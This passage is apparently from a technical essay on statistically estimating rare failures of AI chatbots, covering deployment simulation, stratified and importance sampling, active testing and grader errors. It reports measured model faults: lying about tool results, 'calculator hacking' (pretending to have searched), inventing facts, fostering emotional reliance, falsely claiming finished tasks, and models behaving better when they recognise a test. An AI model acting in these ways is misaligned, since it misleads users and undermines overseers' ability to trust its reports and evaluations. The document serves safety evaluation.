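Suppose an evaluator grades n replies and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and replies fail independently, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

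p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and says it works for samples of more than 30. A surgeon whose last 50 patients all survived an operation can't rule out a death rate of 6%.

The table shows how many replies an evaluator needs to rule out a given failure rate, and how many to measure that rate to within 20%.

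| Failure rate | Replies needed to rule it out, if none fail | Replies needed to measure it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million |

The last column is much larger because a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20% requires about 96 observed failures. The middle column is a best case because it assumes no failures, and a single failure would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

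The more severe a failure is, the more failure-free replies it takes to show that it contributes little harm. In the invented example, a crisis failure has a severity of 5,000, and Model B's other failures do 0.0579 units of harm per conversation. If a random sample of n conversations contains no crisis failures, crises could still do as much as 5,000 × 3/n units of harm per conversation. That is less than the harm from the other failures only if n is above about 259,000. For a failure with a severity of a million, n would have to be above about 52 million.

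Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discuss the standard for passenger aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They show that if testers have no other reason for confidence, a period without failure implies only a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. Even a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

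A popular chatbot can have 30 million conversations in a day, but until a company releases a new model, all the conversations it has collected are with the old one.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

A company can get around this by having the new model answer messages that people sent to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

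1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
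4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grading procedure for each one, and measure what share of the replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Each forecast, like a platform's prevalence figure, already combines traffic share with failure rate, so an evaluator only has to multiply it by the severity of the failure to get expected harm.

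Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of fault. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

The sample was drawn at random from only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and "temporary chats", which users can choose for a single conversation. People may well prefer temporary chats for the most sensitive subjects, in which case the sample would contain too few of the conversations where failures are most serious.

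Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations.

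### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

Before a release, a company mainly wants to know which faults will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts, which OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, which gives 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and the hard prompts in seven.

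The gap is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 changes. Every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts for extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted each of these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the remaining ten changes and the hard prompts on seven. The ties reveal a weakness in the hard prompts, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But the actual extremism rates are based on very few cases. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000, for example, is about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

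For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, so neither was much better than guessing.

### Predicting the rate itself

The actual rates often differ by less than a factor of two from one model to the next, so a company could also assume that they will stay the same. Williams and colleagues tested this method against the simulation for GPT-5.4, using the previous model's actual rates as the forecast. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

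| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The rate more than tripled, and anyone relying on GPT-5.2's figures would have missed the increase. But the simulation also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance (encouraging users to depend on the chatbot in harmful ways), and the actual rate rose by a factor of 2.5. This miss isn't among the 13 changes above because OpenAI's hard prompts don't cover emotional reliance.

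Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming the old rates still held. It was closer to the true rate in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally accurate, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66).

That average depends heavily on common faults. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the failures that later occurred, so an error in a common category counts for much more than an error in a rare one. Without the most common fault, inventing facts, the simulation would have scored better than the other method. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method is better for rare, serious faults.

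Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some faults are much more common than others in every model, so even reusing an older model's rates can give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, and both methods have about that median error for GPT-5.4.

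The simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A company can't use this pattern to decide when to trust a forecast, since it doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the old rates, because it singles out the categories where assuming no change works worst. Still, a company most needs to know about large changes, which the old rates can never predict.

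The simulation also predicted rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories. To turn a hard-prompt score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fair but imperfect test. Williams and colleagues published forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the alternative methods. Correcting these made the simulation look worse by comparison, and they report the corrected results.

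The forecasts for harmful content were too low in eight of 11 categories. Before a release, a forecast that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high.

Even a perfect simulation would give imprecise estimates for the rarest categories. If self-harm failures occur in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a replay of 200,000 prefixes will contain about ten. If it contains exactly ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. To measure the rate to within 20%, OpenAI would have to replay nearly two million prefixes.

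### The error on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by only a factor of three.

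A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its actual rate in use. Then

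r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from unrealistic conditions. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below.

Unrealistic conditions were the main cause of the calculator hacking error and most of the other large errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

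If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better. The GPT-5.4 results can't confirm that, because the researchers calculated the split only after the release. But a company can run a similar check before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own conversations. If the replayed and actual rates differ a lot for some fault, the company shouldn't rely on the forecast for that fault.

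Using newer conversations might also help. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been better.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Realistic conditions are harder to create for agents, because an agent's next action depends on the files, websites and programs it is working with, and those may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

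Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. In the basic setup, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

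OpenAI has also used the method for later agents. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful because both models were tested on the same kind of work, but customers may give the agent quite different tasks.

### Finding faults that nobody was looking for

The third step of the method, the audit, is meant to find new kinds of fault. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have found calculator hacking before the real release. This is limited evidence that the audit works, because calculator hacking was relatively common and was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

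An audit needs a larger sample than the rule of three suggests, because a single strange reply may not stand out as a new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times. They allow for up to ten new kinds and want at most a 5% chance of missing any that is common enough to matter. Each kind can then have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so it must appear about 20 times on average. The limit on the rate of a missed kind is therefore about 20/n instead of 3/n, or 2.9 per 100,000 for roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations.

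The audit found no new kind of fault in GPT-5.4's real traffic. If the audit is as reliable as assumed, any new kind of fault it missed occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. But a fault just below that rate would still occur almost 3,000 times in every 100 million replies.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared these conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

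Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

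Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test with five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a fault that affects 1 reply in 1,000 from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but usually couldn't use it to tell whether a new release has doubled the rate.

With WildChat, errors were about 37 times as large for six faults as for the others. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most relevant to agents, and they include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and falsely claiming to have finished a task. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6 for misaligned behaviour as a whole, which includes all six faults. WildChat is still a poor source for estimating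 these faults, because about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge, for example, whether a model knew that a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the forecasts' error only slightly on average, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

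The sample is also too small to estimate failure rates on rare, serious inputs. By Yu and colleagues' count, self-harm makes up about 0.05% of WildChat, or roughly 50 of every 100,000 conversations. Even if a model handled all 50 well, its failure rate on self-harm could be as high as 6%. WildChat rankings of models agreed closely with Petri's tests of high-stakes behaviour, as described earlier, but rankings don't show how often each model fails.

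### What replay misses

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day after release. Replaying more conversations would help, but checking 30 million replies with a separate grader for each of 20 faults would take 600 million gradings. Including more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling usually takes fewer gradings.

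A larger replay also wouldn't show how people will use abilities that the old model didn't have. If the old model couldn't work on its own for a whole day, its logs contain few requests for a day's work and no examples of what goes wrong twenty hours into a task. Attackers also adapt to each new model, so the prompts that failed against the old one don't reliably predict what they will try next. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which all come from one series of similar models, don't show that the method would still work after a large jump in capabilities.

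Harm that builds over many turns is also hard to detect, because the new model writes only one reply per conversation and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose the old model never confirms a user's delusion, while the new model confirms it in 2% of replies if the previous reply didn't and in 90% if the previous reply did. In a replay, the previous reply always comes from the old model, so the measured failure rate is 2%. In real 50-turn conversations with the new model, about 14% of its replies would confirm the delusion.

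In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may be because most of the faults they track can happen in a single reply. Emotional reliance, however, could plausibly grow over a conversation. Its actual rate was three times the forecast, although unrealistic conditions could also explain that error.

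## Sampling serious inputs more often and weighting them back

In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about one crisis. An evaluator can instead test hundreds of crises and then weight the results to correct for including so many.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest version of this is stratified sampling:

1. Divide all traffic into strata, so that every conversation belongs to exactly one.
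2. Measure each stratum's share of traffic, p, from the logs.
3. Draw n conversations at random from each stratum and score the harm in each reply, which is zero if the reply is acceptable and its severity if it fails.
4. Multiply each stratum's average harm, h̄, by its traffic share, and add up the results.

estimate = Σ p·h̄

The evaluator can choose any number of tests for each stratum without biasing the estimate, because the traffic shares restore the real mix. The numbers only affect its precision:

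variance = Σ p²·σ²/n

Here σ is the standard deviation of harm within a stratum, which measures how much harm varies between conversations. If a share f of replies fail and every failure has severity s, then σ = s·√(f(1 − f)). The square root of the estimate's variance is its standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

### Dividing the tests between strata

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the split that makes the variance as small as possible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write a for p²·σ², so that the variance is Σ a/n. One extra test in a stratum reduces the variance by about a/n². At the best split this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a test from one stratum to another would help. So n² is proportional to a, and

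n ∝ p·σ

The table applies this rule, called Neyman allocation, to 1,000 tests of Model A.

| | Routine | Personal advice | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share, p | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of harm, σ | 0.14 | 2.8 | 1,500 |
| p·σ | 0.133 | 0.137 | 1.5 |
| Tests | 75 | 78 | 847 |

The standard error is 0.056, about a tenth of Model A's expected harm of 0.539. A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of 1.58, so simple random sampling would need about 800 times as many tests to reach the same precision.

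The random sample is even less useful than that figure suggests, because almost no sample of this size gives an estimate near 0.539. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains no crisis failure, and the estimate is then about 0.04. If it contains one, the estimate is about 5.

Other ways of dividing the 1,000 tests come close to the best one:

| Method | Routine / advice / crisis | Standard error |
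|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | left to chance | 1.58 |
| In proportion to traffic | 950 / 49 / 1 | 1.50 |
| Equal numbers | 333 each | 0.083 |
| In proportion to traffic share × severity | 137 / 141 / 722 | 0.058 |
| Neyman allocation | 75 / 78 / 847 | 0.056 |

Dividing traffic into strata hardly helps if the evaluator samples each stratum in proportion to its traffic. Testing equal numbers of inputs from each stratum gets most of the gain. With k strata, the variance of the estimate under an equal split is at most k times the variance under the best split.

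Splitting by traffic share times severity does almost as well as Neyman allocation and doesn't require knowing the failure rates. It is the safest split when they are unknown, because it minimises the largest variance that any set of failure rates could produce. For Model B, too, its standard error is within 4% of the best possible.

The 800-fold saving applies only to the conversations that someone has to test and grade. To find 847 real crises when 1 conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, the evaluator has to sort through about 847,000 conversations, presumably with a classifier that takes little compute. Writing artificial crises is easier, but the model may fail on them more or less often than on real ones.

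Grading may also cost more in some strata. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that if each test in a stratum costs c, the number of tests n should be proportional to p·σ/√c. If clinicians have to grade the crisis conversations, at 25 times the cost of grading others, the ratio of crisis tests to routine ones should be a fifth of what it would be if the costs were equal.

### When the failure rates are guesses

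Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure, but a rough guess is usually good enough. Suppose the evaluator guesses that Model A fails in 1% of crises, when the true rate is 10%. The tests then split 173 / 179 / 648, and the standard error rises only from 0.056 to 0.061.

A pilot sample can replace the guess, but taking a small pilot at face value can be worse than guessing. Suppose the evaluator first tests 33 conversations from each stratum. Model B fails in 1% of crises, so there is a 72% chance that its pilot contains no crisis failures. The estimated standard deviation for crises is then zero, and the formula assigns them no further tests. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments that compare treatments.

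Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%. Two rules that relied on small early samples to divide the labels among strata had between 4 and 79 times the squared error of the ideal split, while sampling equally from each stratum had at most 1.5 times. The pattern was similar with a real classifier of online comments. Of 2,000 labels, one of the rules assigned 1,506 to a stratum that should have received 703.

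A simple remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results. If Model A's pilot finds one failure in routine conversations, none in advice and three in crises, the adjusted failure rates are 2/35, 1/35 and 4/35. Of the remaining 901 tests, 101 then go to routine conversations, 74 to advice and 726 to crises. The standard error is 0.059, even if the evaluator leaves the pilot out of the final estimate. If a pilot finds no failures anywhere, the adjusted rates are all equal, and the tests are split in proportion to traffic share times severity.

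Yamin's more careful version calculates a confidence interval for each stratum's standard deviation and uses the midpoint, so a small pilot moves the split only slightly. For N observations, Yamin recommends a pilot of roughly N^(2/3), or about 100 out of 1,000. Morikawa and colleagues instead update the split after every test. Their method draws a plausible standard deviation for each stratum, given the results so far, and runs the next test where it would reduce the variance most. Strata with few tests have a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps running some tests in them. In the five-stratum simulation, the squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

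Pilots are even less reliable when a few outcomes are far more extreme than the rest. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, advise against using small pilots for Neyman allocation in that case. Harm is likely to follow this pattern even among crisis conversations. If a pilot contained several clumsy replies but none that encourages suicide, the evaluator would greatly underestimate σ. Setting a minimum number of tests for each serious stratum, as Morikawa and colleagues recommend, gives some protection.

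### Giving each conversation its own weight

Strata treat all the conversations in a group alike. If the evaluator has a risk score for each conversation, they can instead choose riskier ones more often, whatever group they belong to. Let P(x) be the share of traffic made up by input x, and h(x) the average harm from the model's reply to it. The evaluator draws inputs from a proposal distribution, Q(x), which favours the risky ones. Multiplying and dividing by Q gives

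Σ P(x)·h(x) = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·h(x)

The left side is expected harm in real traffic. The right side is the average of w·h in a sample drawn from Q, where w = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. Estimating harm this way is called importance sampling, and it works only if Q gives a nonzero probability to every input that could do harm.

Stratified sampling uses the same kind of weights. In the 1,000 tests of Model A, each routine conversation has a weight of 12.7 and each crisis a weight of 0.0012.

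Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that the best proposal distribution is proportional to P(x)·h(x). If a given input caused the same amount of harm each time it was run, w·h would be identical for every input, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution, because it requires knowing the harm in advance, but sampling with a good risk score comes close to it.

Often the evaluator has a fixed pool of M logged conversations and gives each one a known probability π of entering the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, is

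average harm ≈ (1/M)·Σ h/π

with the sum taken over the sampled conversations. A conversation enters the sample with probability π and then counts as h/π, so on average it contributes exactly h. One with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for itself and 49 others. As Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* explains, the formula works whether or not the same item can be drawn more than once.

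The evaluator has to know these probabilities, so a hand-picked set of serious cases can't be used to estimate a rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real conversations, keeps the two kinds of sample separate. Of the 1,169 usable messages in its proportional sample, only 40 required the model to remember something from much earlier. The researchers searched the remaining messages and found 364 more that did. The extra messages make it easier to compare models on memory, but only the proportional sample can be used to estimate how often users' messages require it.

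### How one huge weight can ruin an estimate

Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu in *Inverse Probability Weighting* (2026). A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. The circus statistician gives Sambo, an elephant of average size, a 99% chance of selection and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 49, so each has a 1 in 4,900 chance. If Sambo is chosen, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If the huge Jumbo is chosen, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. These absurd estimates would average out to the right total over many repetitions, but the owner makes only one selection.

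One alternative, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the sampling weights instead of the known size of the pool. If only one elephant is sampled, it estimates the herd's total weight as 50 times that elephant's weight, which is at least sensible. Pinterest's prevalence estimate has this form.

Effective sample size is a common check for the problem:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of tests when all weights are equal and approaches 1 as a single weight dominates the total. If 999 conversations have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. If the heavily weighted conversation is a failure, the Hájek estimate of the failure rate is at least 50%, regardless of the other 999 results. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a stricter measure, based only on the largest weight, that would be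 about 2 here.

Owen gives an example of estimating the chance that a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days. The first attempt at importance sampling, which made every task four times as long on average, failed. It produced many late projects, but 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one simulation carried 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that would normally determine the finish date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

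But a sample with a low effective sample size can still measure expected harm precisely. The 1,000 stratified tests of Model A have an effective sample size of only 83, yet they measure expected harm as precisely as about 800,000 random tests. The 83 describes how precisely they measure the ordinary failure rate. Because only 75 of the tests are routine conversations, the standard error for Model A's 2% failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a simple random sample. An evaluator who wants both numbers may need two samples, or one that compromises between the two goals.

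### Using a classifier to find likely failures

The risk score usually comes from a classifier, a model that predicts which conversations contain failures. Grading only the conversations with high scores misses any failures that the classifier scores low. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain 100 failures, and a classifier flags 1,000 conversations containing 80 of them. An evaluator who grades only the flagged conversations will count 80 failures and have no way of knowing that 20 are missing.

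The evaluator also has to sample conversations that the classifier considers safe, and this part of the estimate is usually the noisiest. A random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations will contain no failures about 82% of the time. In that case, by the rule of three, there could still be about 300 failures among the unflagged conversations. If the sample contains one failure, it counts as 99. Using the classifier's full range of scores instead of a yes-or-no flag helps, because the evaluator can then sample doubtful conversations more often than plainly harmless ones.

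Mixing some ordinary traffic into the proposal distribution prevents extreme weights. If a share λ of draws comes from P and the rest from Q, the weight is

w = P / (λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≤ 1/λ

With λ at 10%, no weight can exceed 10. Owen suggests values from 10% to 50%. Setting λ in this range protects against a poor classifier but loses some precision if the classifier is very good.

Another safeguard is to combine risk scores with strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the labels between strata in proportion to traffic, then use scores to choose items within each stratum. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding strata raised this to 1.65 times. On a set of handwritten digits, however, sampling by score alone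 was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 2.2 times for the combination. Strata are therefore mainly useful as protection against bad scores.

### Learning where a model fails

An evaluator can also start without a classifier and learn the proposal distribution from the failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers turned nine problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, taking the most common answer from several attempts at each version.

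The failures were concentrated on particular values. In one template, about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures involved a single cup of water, which the model unnecessarily converted into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues find such patterns with the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each round, it takes only the versions the model got wrong, weights them to correct for how they were drawn, and calculates how often each name or number appears among them. It then moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

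In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The median saving was much smaller, a factor of 4.6 across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most attempts per answer and 10% mixing, and one of those combinations had no saving.

The saving also depended on the number of attempts per version, falling from 156-fold with 16 attempts to 2.8-fold with eight and about 1.1-fold with four. Taking the most common answer removes random slips and leaves the model's consistent errors, which are easier to find. Kim and colleagues say the method may work less well for chatbots, which normally give a user one answer.

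The method revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would hide. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.061% against 0.025%). Both rates are far above one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues excluded cases with too few failures to measure from the comparison, and where a model never failed, they give only an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 190,000. The cross-entropy method can't improve its proposal distribution until it has sampled a failure, so it can't find the very rarest failures by itself.

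An evaluator could write conversation templates with lists of possible values, although real conversations don't come in that form. A crisis template might vary the user's age, the length of the conversation and how openly the user mentions suicide. The method could then show which combinations the model handles badly, but to estimate a failure rate for real traffic, the evaluator would need to know how common each combination is.

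### Active testing of language models

Active testing methods choose which test items to label so that a model's score can be estimated with fewer labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate model that takes little compute to run to predict where the model under test will do badly. They sample those items more often, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Even a surrogate a tenth of the size of the model under test worked well, and the error of the estimate was typically 25–50% lower than with random sampling.

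In one case, active testing with the larger surrogate did badly because the answer key contained errors. Of the 45 items on which the tested model seemed to do worst, 75% had incorrect labels. Removing the suspicious items fixed the problem. A method that looks for failures will also find mislabelled items that only look like failures.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that giving each item its own weight did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that the tested model was uncertain about. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so they received a huge weight when they were.

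Liu and colleagues use strata instead. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and questions on which its answers vary by similar amounts go into the same stratum. Each stratum then gets a number of labels proportional to its size times

√(r(1 − r)) + 0.75

where r is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 keeps any stratum from being sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. This caution limits both the damage from a bad surrogate and the possible gain. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling.

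These savings are much smaller than the 800-fold saving in the invented example, mainly because the benchmarks count every error equally and errors on them are fairly common. In the example, the standard deviation of harm is more than 10,000 times as large in crises as in routine conversations. Oversampling saves the most when an evaluator already knows which inputs could lead to the most harm.

### Missing strata and changing traffic

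That dependence on prior knowledge is also the main objection to these methods. Suppose Model A has a serious weakness in another kind of conversation, which has the same traffic share, severity and failure rate as crises. Nobody has thought of it, so the evaluator has counted these conversations as routine. Model A's true expected harm is then about 1.04, but the stratified test will probably give an estimate of about 0.54, with a standard error of 0.056. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but the 75 routine tests have only a 0.8% chance of including one of the hidden failures, compared with about 10% for a simple random sample of 1,000.

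Methods that learn from failures can also miss a whole kind of failure. Owen applies the cross-entropy method to an event that can happen in either of two equally likely ways. The method concentrates on one of them, so its estimate is about half the true probability. Effective sample size may not reveal the problem, because it depends only on the weights of the samples drawn.

Every conversation should therefore belong to some stratum, including one for "everything else", but a handful of tests in that stratum won't be enough to find new problems. Failures hidden there would take about 30,000 random conversations to find reliably, as Model A's crisis failures would. Grading that many is usually practical only with automation, so it makes sense to run a large, automatically graded random sample alongside the smaller, carefully graded one. When the random sample reveals a new kind of serious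 failure, the evaluator can give it its own stratum, as with incident reports.

Traffic shares also change. If crises rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, Model A's expected harm nearly doubles, even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can update stratified results by putting the new shares into the formula, without running more tests. But this works only if the conversations within each stratum stay much the same. If more of the people in crisis are teenagers, or their conversations get longer, the old crisis failure rate may no longer apply.

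Even without any change, errors in the shares can matter as much as errors in the tests. If the evaluator found 100 crises in 100,000 logged conversations, the 0.1% share has a standard error of about a tenth of its value. That adds an error of about 0.05 to Model A's expected harm, almost as much as the 0.056 from the tests. The evaluator could reduce this added error by measuring the shares on a few million conversations, but not by grading more crises.

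## Correcting for grader errors when failures are rare

The sampling calculations so far have treated every grade as correct. But models do most of the grading in large evaluations, and they make mistakes. If failures are rare enough, a grader that is right 99.9% of the time can still make the estimated failure rate many times too high.

### Why a good grader gives the wrong rate

In the invented example, Model A mishandles a crisis in one of every 10,000 conversations. Suppose a grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be roughly:

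| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The measured failure rate is 0.109%, 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags mark real failures. Halving Model A's crisis failures would reduce the number of flags by only 4%, so the measured rate would barely show the improvement.

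False flags distort expected harm even more, because the evaluator multiplies them by severity. If each counted as 5,000 units of harm, they would add about 5 units per conversation, nine times Model A's true total of 0.539.

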